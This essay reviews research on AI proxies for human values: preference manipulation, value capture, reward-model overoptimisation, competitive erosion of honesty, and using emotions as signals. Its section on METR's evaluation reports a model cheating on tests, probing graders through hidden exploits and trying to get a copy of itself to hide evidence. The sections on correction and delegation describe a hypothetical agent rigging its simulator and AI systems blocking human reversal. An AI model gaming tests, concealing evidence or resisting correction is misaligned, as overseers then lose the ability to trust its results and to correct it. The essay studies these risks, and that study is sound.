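Relying on the preferences a person starts with is less cautious than it looks. It protects Bob if he begins as a sceptic, but if he begins as a conspiracy theorist, it requires the system to keep him one and to win him back if he changes his mind. It can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition should push him into poetry and keep him there. The same problem affects the suggestion that a man who has given up human company for a chatbot has lost something if he would have refused the change beforehand, because people would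 also have refused some changes that they were later right to welcome.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is the veto, which permits a system only if the person would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system, under every set of preferences they could come to hold. A good language tutor might pass. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because the sceptic and the conspiracy theorist want opposite things.

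We can't tell from the numbers which answer is right. If we replace conspiracy theories with piano practice, which a child hates at first and later loves, the same −100 and +100 describe the effect of a good teacher. The important difference between the two cases may be how the change came about. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can also have preferences about changes in their preferences. Someone could then accept being persuaded by argument but not by repetition.

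### Value capture

People can also adopt a product's measure of success without any system steering them towards it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because their Fitbits showed too few steps. He doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

In his definition, value capture starts with a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. They encounter a simplified version of those values in their surroundings, often a number, and it comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it to their own life. Using a step count as a rough guide to health is not value capture if the person sometimes checks whether they feel better and would drop the count if they didn't. Value capture can also leave a person's stated preferences unchanged. An academic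 may sincerely say that she values understanding while judging her articles by their citations, so a survey of her values would not detect the change.

Nguyen's main evidence is sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's study of the *US News & World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools with different missions, which made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, online discussions between applicants suggested that most simply wanted the highest-ranked school. Some were being prudent, because employers also look at the rankings, and it is hard to tell from these discussions how many had changed their values.

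The kind of manipulation in the simulations depends on a system whose score rises when the user's preferences change, but value capture can happen without such a system. A pedometer can capture its owner's values without learning anything about him, and he may have bought it because he hoped to care more about walking. Manipulation and value capture can overlap, since Nguyen also counts someone brainwashed into adopting a metric as captured. But penalizing preference shifts in a ranking algorithm would not prevent value capture by a follower count displayed beside every user's name.

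Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases, but points out that every proxy distorts what it stands for and many are still useful. The harm therefore needs explaining. Nguyen's explanation is that people do better when they adjust their values to how their lives are going. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard difficulty grades and was miserable. He then made elegant climbing his goal and began to enjoy himself. Institutional metrics are hard to adjust in this way because they need to mean the same thing for everyone.

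This suggests judging a changed preference by whether the person would still notice if the new goal suited them badly, and could then revise it. That test doesn't side with the earlier or the later self. The couple with the Fitbits might fail it. Bob might fail it too, but if he is happy as a conspiracy theorist, his feelings will give him no reason to reconsider.

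## Does the problem grow as AI systems become more capable?

In the example of the news app, a system that planned one week ahead left the reader's tastes alone, while one that planned two weeks ahead changed them to raise its total. The more capable system did more harm. The argument that this holds generally has three steps:

1. Proxies stay imperfect, because nobody can write down everything that people value.
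2. Stronger optimisers are better at finding states where the proxy is high and true utility is low.
3. As people hand more decisions to AI systems, fewer places remain where somebody protects the values that the proxies leave out.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gave an influential version of this argument in *What failure looks like*. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure and worried that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

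### Will proxies stay imperfect?

No proxy will match true utility exactly, but a small error may not matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* explains why the errors might stay too large for a very capable agent. Its example is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. A full description of one safe future might take terabytes of data, and the agent probably couldn't bring about that exact future. The objective would therefore have to identify millions or billions of alternatives, which would require far more information than designers could supply.

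The theorem behind this estimate assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. Human values are more predictable than that. For example, a system that knows people hate blackouts can make a good guess at how they would feel about losing their water supply.

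Language models already make guesses like this, and more capable models presumably guess better. This is a serious reply to the claim that proxies must stay badly wrong. But a model can understand a value without having been trained to pursue it. In the earlier example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to hang up on her sister. A chatbot that understands her well can predict that she would benefit from thinking about her sister's side, and also that she would give a thumbs-up if told she was right. If training rewards thumbs-ups, the chatbot will use its understanding to please her.

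Developers can make better use of a capable model's understanding by having it judge whether a reply is good for the user, and rewarding the chatbot according to that judgement. The judgement then becomes the proxy. It may be far better than a thumbs-up, but it has to stay accurate while another capable model searches for replies that score well on it.

### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study, measured how far a proxy can be optimized before it fails. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers and used these as proxies.

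They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other way was reinforcement learning, as in ordinary chatbot training. Both methods raised the gold score at first and then lowered it. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

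Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, so it measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The table applies the formula with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

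| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted. But after choosing the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, they tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the results well.

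The curves show that optimising harder against a fixed proxy eventually backfires, but not that a more capable model makes things worse. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. Making the reward model larger helped in these experiments, because β fell steadily with its size.

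That is evidence against the second step of the argument, but it comes from only two sizes of model, both small by current standards. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could. They also cite a 2022 study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, which found phase transitions in some other training environments, where a slightly more capable agent switches to a different strategy and its true reward drops sharply. A smooth curve fitted to weaker agents would not predict such a drop.

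Some newer training methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods also overoptimise, and that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. It also reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, which again suggests that some errors shrink as models grow.

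More ratings help as well, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a chatbot can improve when its developers have M comparisons between answers and allow a KL divergence of K from the original model:

achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

When the number of ratings is the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 41 per cent, and doubling the gain would take a trillion comparisons. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow only in line with log M, because optimising beyond that risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and report that it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

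All three sets of experiments use another model's judgments as the ground truth. They measure how far a proxy departs from those judgments, but they don't detect differences between the judgments and what people value.

### A test score that depended on cheating

A test score is a proxy for ability, and a capable model can raise its score without showing the ability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

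| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR said none of these figures was a robust measurement. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check.

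METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The argument predicts this, but one model can't establish a trend. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats. Training could matter more than capability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the model's 11.3-hour horizon roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.6 Sol was not exceptionally capable by METR's usual rule, but that rule shortens the measured horizon of any model that cheats a lot.

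METR found it reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

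### Correcting a proxy in time

People often notice that a proxy has gone wrong and replace it before it does much damage. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply to Christiano's essay, gives an example from the early days of computing. The mathematician George Dantzig used an efficient optimisation method he had invented to plan his diet. The computer's first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he stopped using the method and ate sensibly instead.

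According to this reply, strong optimisers do find bad states, but people will intervene when that happens. There is plenty of evidence for this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* acknowledges that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that designers could usually fix the objective. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days.

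Gao and colleagues also calculated how regular correction would change their reinforcement learning curve. If developers pause at regular intervals to collect fresh ratings and train a new reward model, dividing training into k rounds, this adds β × d × log k to the gold score under some simplifying assumptions. With ten rounds, training could go ten times as far before the gold score peaked. They had not tested this and expected it to stop working beyond some number of rounds.

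Dantzig could correct his mistake easily because he could read the menu before eating, the error was obvious, and nobody stood to make money from the vinegar. The agent that runs the electricity grid would be harder to correct. Suppose its objective rewards it for reducing outages and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages happen when a high sensor reading causes protective equipment to shut down part of the grid. The agent raises the limits that trigger these shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both measures improve until there is a catastrophic blackout. An engineer who spotted either trick could rule it out, but there may be too many such tricks to list in advance. Correction works best when a failure becomes visible while the harm is still small.

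### Competition and delegation

Somebody must also have the power to make the correction. One of Christiano's examples is a police force that tries to reduce complaints and increase residents' reported sense of security. It can do this by preventing crime, or by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. A more capable system is better at both, and the second may be easier. People would notice some of the deception and adjust the measures. In Christiano's story, though, systems that are very good at managing people's beliefs eventually outpace people's ability to understand what is going on.

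By the time people discover that a proxy is bad, it may be too late to go back. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Those systems could prevent people from undoing the change, and nobody would have another way to get the work done. This is his answer to the objection that people will correct bad proxies in time, and it assumes that they delegate that much before they discover what is wrong.

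Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, described a process that can erode values even if everyone measures them correctly. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), he argued that decision-makers have a reason to sacrifice any value that conflicts with competitive performance. For example, the imaginary platform that stopped autoplay at midnight refused to make that sacrifice and went out of business.

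*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this from single companies to whole societies and argues that people could lose influence without any AI system deceiving anyone or seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, that reason would weaken. Losses of influence could also reinforce one another. Companies that employed few people could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to protect their remaining influence.

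This argument is about a possible future, and its central assumption, that people without economic value lose political power, is open to question. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians work hard for their votes. But pensioners live under institutions that working people staff and pay for, so their position is only weak evidence about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

### Models trained to win an audience

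Competition could erode honesty well before it erodes anyone's political power. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by training two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Another language model simulated 20 readers with different personalities, who chose between two messages at a time. The more effective of the two training methods taught the models to write the messages that most readers chose and to predict the readers' comments.

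El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that another model judged to misrepresent a product or contain disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
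| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also rose by two or three percentage points, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media rose by less than half a point. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

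The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's social media posts. Most of the other increases were also small in absolute terms. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter while its win rate rose, so a model can win over an audience without making more false claims. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but only for one model and one task. Because both models were about the same size, the experiment can't show whether the trade-off between persuasion and honesty would be worse in more capable models.

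The simulated customers also never received what they bought. A real customer who ordered a silicone case and got a plastic one could return it, leave a bad review and shop elsewhere. In the United States, the seller might also be breaking the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. These pressures are the main reply to the claim that competition removes whatever the proxies leave out. Because of reputation, law and the loss of customers, a company that ignores some values loses money.

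These pressures work well when customers can discover the harm and know whom to blame. They do much less for someone who reads a false death toll and never checks it, or who would like to leave an app that all her friends use. El and Zou point out that the harm from disinformation usually falls on the public, while the company responsible may pay only if a court finds it liable. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the pressures could also weaken over time, because they depend on customers having money to spend and citizens having influence over the law.

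### Slow erosion and sudden catastrophe

Christiano's essay describes two possible failures. In one, people gradually lose the ability to get anything they can't measure. In the other, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Kovarik and colleagues use the name Extinction-level Goodhart's Law for the claim that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". The reasoning is that an extremely powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a use for almost everything in the world, including what people need to survive, and could get around any restriction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. Even if it is, the version they examine doesn't specify how much optimisation counts as extreme.

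The experiments on proxies are mostly relevant to slow erosion. The overoptimisation curves show answers getting steadily worse, and *Moloch's Bargain* describes messages becoming somewhat less honest. In both cases, the researchers could measure the loss and could have gone back to the earlier model. METR's result is more relevant to the concern about catastrophe, because it involves a model getting around restrictions. But METR caught the model and did not believe it could fully automate AI research.

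Slow erosion could also end in a permanent loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a gradual loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to recover. Delegating decisions to AI systems is not enough, because people may keep the right to overrule those systems and the means to replace them. Experiments that show a proxy damaging something people value do not establish that people will be unable to repair the damage. A reversible loss can still be serious, such as a generation growing up short of sleep and estranged from their families, even if their children do better.

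## Why might emotions reveal what people value?

A better proxy would have to carry more information about what people care about than clicks and ratings do. Mazeika and colleagues look for that information in emotional evaluation signals. These are evidence of how a person feels, such as a self-report, a comparison, an expression or a heart rate, that a system uses to infer what the person values. They cite psychologists and philosophers in support, but these writers make different claims, and some support the proposal much less than others.

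### Emotions as evaluations

Suppose an airline cancels the last flight of the evening, and three passengers hear the announcement.

| What the passenger cares about | How they evaluate the cancellation | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an interview he dreads | It helps, because the threat has gone for now | Relief |
| Reaching her father in hospital before he dies | It gets in the way, and she can do nothing about it | Fear |
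| Getting home for his daughter's birthday | It gets in the way, and he blames the airline | Anger |

Appraisal theory explains emotions by how people assess events. The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered it in the 1960s, and Nico Frijda and Klaus Scherer later developed versions of it. In *Appraisal theories of emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues describe appraisal as a process that assesses what an event means for a person's concerns, which include needs, attachments, values and current goals. People assess whether the event matters to them, whether it helps or obstructs a goal, how certain it is, who caused it and whether they can cope with it. They often do this automatically and without awareness.

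If concerns and circumstances produce emotions in a regular way, an observer can also reason backwards from the emotions. *Appraisal Processes in Emotion* states that a person's interpretation of a situation can be predicted from their emotional reaction, and vice versa. But the backward inference is less definite. We can infer from the third passenger's anger that the cancellation obstructed something he cares about and that he blames someone for it, but he might be angry about the birthday or about the fare. If he is still angry after a refund, the fare becomes a less likely explanation.

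The same theory predicts that people will react to the same event with different emotions. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) reports an unpublished survey that asked more than 3,000 working adults in several countries how they would feel if they overheard two friends saying unpleasant things about them. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Anger was the most common, at 42.8 per cent, followed by sadness at 38.3 per cent and contempt at 23.8 per cent, while 14.2 per cent said they would react with good humour. A system that predicted anger for everyone would be wrong about more than half of these people, so it needs information about the person as well as the event.

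### What people choose and what they enjoy

Engagement is a record of choices. Economists also usually infer how much people value things from their choices, assuming that people know what they will enjoy and choose it. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes an outcome's decision utility, which is its weight in a person's choices, from its experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it feels.

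They illustrate the difference with a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, but he never remembers the shock, so he uses both equally often. His choices suggest that the toasters are equally good, but anyone who saw him snatch his hand away from the shock could tell that one is worse for him.

To measure the experienced utility of a whole episode, Kahneman and colleagues add up how it feels from moment to moment:

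total utility = sum of (feeling at each moment × time spent feeling that way)

This formula follows if adding a neutral stretch to an episode doesn't change its value, improving one moment never makes the whole worse, and raising the feeling in two episodes by the same amount for the same time doesn't change their ranking. Suppose two people each watch videos for 40 minutes, one at an average of +3 on a scale from −5 to +5 and the other at −1. Their watch time is the same, but their totals are 120 and −40. A positive total doesn't show that the time was well spent, because the viewer might have had a better evening with friends.

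People with perfect memories can also choose things they don't enjoy. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge distinguish "wanting", a motivational pull that cues often trigger, from "liking", the pleasure of having the thing. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they review evidence that the brain's dopamine systems produce wanting but not liking. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant areas never ate voluntarily, yet still licked their lips normally when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without appearing to enjoy it more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported increasingly wanting alcohol, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

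A video's thumbnail could work as a cue of this kind, drawing the viewer on whether or not the last few videos were any good. Uncertainty may strengthen the pull. Robinson and Berridge report that a cue followed by a reward half the time attracts rats more strongly than one followed by a reward every time, and the rewards in a feed are similarly unpredictable. If cues affect viewers this way, the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would have a basis in the brain. A platform that knew how the session felt to the viewer could tell whether she was enjoying it or only being drawn on by cues.

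Applying Robinson and Berridge's theory to feeds is speculative, however. They devised it to explain drug addiction in vulnerable people and now extend it to some behavioural addictions, such as compulsive gambling, but they offer no evidence about ordinary viewing. Not all neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking in the same way, either. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory, in which the same specification of a reward accounts for both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it. The paper calls the dissociation between wanting and liking "apparent". People can clearly pursue things they don't enjoy, but the addiction research doesn't show how much ordinary viewing is like that.

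### Three claims about emotion and value

David Hume argued in 1740 that we find the wrongness of a murder by noticing our own feeling of disapproval, not by examining the facts of the case, however closely. He was explaining where values come from, and people can have warm feelings about honesty or courage as well as about their own comfort. Henry Sidgwick, writing in the late nineteenth century, asked instead what is worth having for its own sake. He answered that it is pleasure, by which he meant any experience a person finds desirable while having it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have recently defended a similar view.

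Mazeika and colleagues cite Hume when they call emotions strong indicators of what people value, and Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer when they treat pleasantness as a measure of wellbeing. This runs together claims that need separate support:

- Emotions are evidence of what people value.
- Pleasant emotions are part of what is valuable.
- Pleasant emotions are all that is valuable, a view known as hedonism.

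The woman who asks a chatbot whether she was right to hang up on her sister does so because she feels guilty, and her guilt is evidence that she cares about the relationship. The chatbot could remove the guilt in one reply by telling her she did nothing wrong. If emotions are only evidence of what people value, that achieves nothing by itself, because it doesn't repair the relationship. If pleasant emotions are also part of what is valuable, her relief counts for something, but the damage to the relationship may outweigh it. On the hedonist view, the damage matters only because of how the sisters and anyone else affected will feel, but that might still be a good reason to suggest that she phone back.

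### Things that matter without being felt

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. In 1974, he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank believing it was real. He thought we would have reason not to plug in, because we want to do these things, not just have the experience of doing them.

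Hedonists reply that people may refuse to enter the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they already have. When people imagine discovering that they have been in such a machine all along, many would rather stay. This makes the refusals weaker evidence against hedonism, but it isn't good evidence for hedonism either, since people might stay out of attachment to the only life they know. Either way, the thought experiment doesn't undermine the claim that emotions are evidence of what people value. If a woman is horrified by the idea of a simulated husband, we can infer from her horror that she values something other than pleasant experience.

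People also care about events they will never experience. A father may want his daughter to flourish long after his death. He won't be alive to react to how her life turns out, and a comforting lie on his deathbed would make him as happy as the truth. However, a system could ask how he feels when he imagines her struggling, and his distress would be evidence of what he wants for her. A system that only records how people feel about the video they are watching would miss such concerns unless the video happened to bring them to mind.

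### False beliefs and slow changes

*The laws of emotion* (Frijda, 1988), partly reproduced in the blog post *From (Frijda 1988)* (2013), describes several regularities that limit what can be inferred from a feeling. One is the law of apparent reality, which holds that people respond emotionally to events they believe are real, and more strongly the more real the events seem. For example, a man who doesn't know that his brother was in hospital may be furious with him for missing their mother's funeral. His anger is good evidence that he values loyalty, but not that his brother was disloyal.

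Hume similarly allowed that a passion can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief. The usual remedy is to go by the feelings people would have if they knew the facts. That is easy in the case of the brother in hospital, but for a political video the platform would have to decide what the facts are. A platform that doesn't do this will count a viewer's relief at a false cancer cure as a success.

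Adaptation is a more serious difficulty for detecting value erosion. According to Frijda's law of change, emotions respond more to actual or expected changes in conditions than to the conditions themselves. A student who loses two hours of sleep one night feels terrible the next day. If her nightly sleep instead shrinks by five minutes a month over two years, she ends up losing the same two hours a night, but there may never be a day when she feels that something has gone wrong. The economist Amartya Sen has raised the same problem for deprived people, who may learn to be content with very little.

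People don't always adapt completely. According to Frijda's law of hedonic asymmetry, pleasure fades with continued satisfaction, while pain may persist for as long as conditions stay bad. People's feelings may therefore still reflect chronic harms after they have stopped reflecting lasting benefits. Adaptation also causes errors in the choices that measures of feeling would replace. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) point out that people underestimate how far they will adapt, so they base their choices on mistaken forecasts. Measuring how people later feel avoids that mistake, but it can't show whether someone who no longer minds a loss has recovered from it or forgotten what she had. Comparing her with similar people who never suffered the loss would help, at least for things like sleep that researchers can measure in other ways.

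### Memories and unreported feelings

A person's later account of a feeling may be inaccurate, even when the feeling itself is a good guide to what she values. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial added 30 seconds in which the water warmed to 15°C. The long trial involved more pain in total, but 69 per cent of participants chose it when they had to repeat one of the two.

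Participants seem to have judged each trial by the average of its worst moment and its end. Among the 21 people whose pain clearly fell as the water warmed, the average pain rating was 8.5 out of 14 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If their pain was never worse than 8.5, the short trial scores 8.5 by this rule and the long trial about 6.5. Seventeen of the 21 chose the long one. Colonoscopy patients judged their procedures in a similar way. Their overall ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst and final moments, but at only 0.03 with how long the procedure lasted.

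A survey at the end of a session on a video app might therefore mostly measure its best moment and its last few minutes. Platforms could instead ask at random moments, or ask separately how long the session felt and how pleasant it was on average, which Kahneman and colleagues suggest as a partial correction. Their experiments used short, passive episodes that were pleasant or unpleasant throughout, so the rule may not fit an evening of mixed videos. Memory also may not always be wrong when it differs from what people felt at the time. A climber who was cold and frightened for most of a week may treasure the memory for decades, and many people would say the week was worth it. Kahneman and colleagues limit their measure to cases where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility the right standard.

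Reports made in the moment can be incomplete as well. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which happy, neutral or angry faces were flashed too briefly for people to notice. Participants' reported mood didn't change, but thirsty participants shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown neutral ones, and those shown angry faces poured and drank less. Behaviour sometimes contains information about feelings that self-reports lack, which is a reason to use emotional signals alongside behaviour, not instead of it.

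### Are emotion categories real?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people construct emotions by interpreting their bodily sensations and situation with concepts learned from their language and culture. On this view, "anger" covers varied experiences that share no common facial expression or bodily response, and speakers of another language may divide up their experiences differently. A model trained on one society's emotion labels might misinterpret the emotions of people elsewhere, even with complete information about their goals.

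Appraisal theorists accept much of the variation but explain it differently. Moors and colleagues expect the same event to produce different emotions in different people, but the same appraisal to produce the same emotion. They cite research in which Japanese participants tended to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans tended to blame others and feel anger. Scherer and Moors also treat naming the emotion as an optional last step, after the evaluation and the feeling. Berridge objects to Barrett's view because he thinks the faces experiment and similar findings show that emotional reactions can occur without the conscious interpretation that he takes her theory to require.

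How much this dispute matters depends on which emotional signal a system uses. Barrett's view is a serious problem for a system that must distinguish awe from admiration, as in the 27-category scheme used by Mazeika and colleagues. It is less of a problem for a system that predicts only valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is), because Barrett accepts that people everywhere have pleasant and unpleasant feelings. But a valence score leaves out much of what makes emotions informative about values. The second and third passengers would both report feeling bad, and that alone wouldn't show which of them blamed the airline.

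### Which uses need which claim

A developer doesn't have to settle whether pleasure is the only good before using emotional signals. Some uses require much less than others.

| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Flagging videos that people watch for a long time but feel bad about, so that staff can investigate | Emotions are evidence of what people value |
| Inferring a user's goals from her reactions to many events | Emotions are evidence, and the system knows enough about her beliefs and situation to interpret them |
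| Adding predicted pleasantness to a ranking formula that also counts other things | Pleasant emotions are part of what is valuable, or usually accompany it |
| Ranking by predicted pleasantness alone | Pleasant emotions are all that is valuable, or maximising them never sacrifices anything else that matters |

The cases in the last row need the most defence. Someone who rejects hedonism could still rank by pleasantness if friendship, knowledge and sleep always rose with it. But a pleasant video at one in the morning competes with sleep, so a system that maximised pleasantness alone would sacrifice sleep, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A hedonist could reply that being tired is unpleasant too, but this would help the student only if the system counted how she feels the next day as well as while watching.

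## How well can models predict how something will make people feel?

Models can predict an average person's reaction to a clear-cut event fairly well. They are much less reliable at identifying the emotion a particular person feels, and few studies have tested whether they can account for differences between people. An emotional objective depends on such predictions, because a recommender has to choose a video before the viewer has reacted to it.

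### Naming the emotion

Mazeika and colleagues built the Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE) dataset to test how well models can predict the emotions a video will evoke. It contains 61,046 clips from Reddit and Instagram, averaging about 14 seconds each, and is more than ten times as large as any earlier collection they list. The researchers removed the sound so that models would judge what happens in a clip rather than its soundtrack. About 13 crowd workers watched each clip, picked the emotions it made them feel from a list of 27, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 10. The list includes joy, fear, awkwardness and "empathic pain", which people feel when they watch someone else get hurt.

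The researchers trained models on 50,000 clips and tested them on the rest. Each model predicted one emotion per clip, and the prediction counted as correct if that emotion was among the three strongest in the workers' combined answers.

| Method | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 11.1% |
| CLIP, an image and text model with no training on the clips | 28.4% |
| Always guessing amusement | 35.7% |
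| R(2+1)D, trained on the clips | 65.6% |
| STAM, trained on the clips | 66.4% |
| VideoMAE, trained on the clips | 68.9% |

The trained models clearly learned something, but the test is lenient. If a skateboarder's fall mostly produces empathic pain, followed by surprise and amusement, a model that answers "amusement" is marked correct. Accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of training clips, so each further gain of the same size would require multiplying the data by the same factor. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how well people do on the same test, so it's hard to tell how many of the remaining errors are avoidable.

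### Ranking clips by pleasantness

Their other dataset, Video to Valence (V2V), contains 26,670 of the same clips. They had workers compare clips and choose the more pleasant one, because people agree more often about such comparisons than about which emotions they feel.

A model trained on V2V watches each clip separately and gives it a score. Training then penalises the model according to the difference between the two scores in a pair:

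loss = −ln σ(score of the more pleasant clip − score of the less pleasant clip)

As in a chatbot's reward model, σ turns the difference into a probability, here the probability that the model assigns to the workers' choice.

| Difference between the scores | Probability given to the workers' choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the wrong direction | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 in the right direction | 0.73 | 0.31 |
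| 3 in the right direction | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training lowers the loss by pushing the two scores apart in the right direction, and it pushes hardest when their order is wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean a neutral feeling, and a clip with a high score might only be less unpleasant than the others. To find out whether an evening of videos was better than no videos, a platform would have to establish a neutral point in some other way.

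The best model ordered 86.7 per cent of the test pairs correctly. Before training on V2V, it had learned to recognise human actions from a separate collection of videos. Without that earlier training, its accuracy was only 63.4 per cent, so it probably judged pleasantness largely from what people in the clips were doing. Adding the emotion labels from VCE to its training made little difference.

Putting three or four clips in order was much harder. The best model ordered 44.6 per cent of the lists correctly, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. The pairwise result would suggest a higher score. A list of three involves two comparisons between neighbours and a list of four involves three, so at the pairwise error rate of 13.3 per cent, the model would have ordered at least 73 per cent of the shorter lists and at least 60 per cent of the longer ones correctly. The comparisons in the lists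 must therefore have been harder than the average pair. A feed has to rank many videos at once, which is more like ordering lists than comparing pairs.

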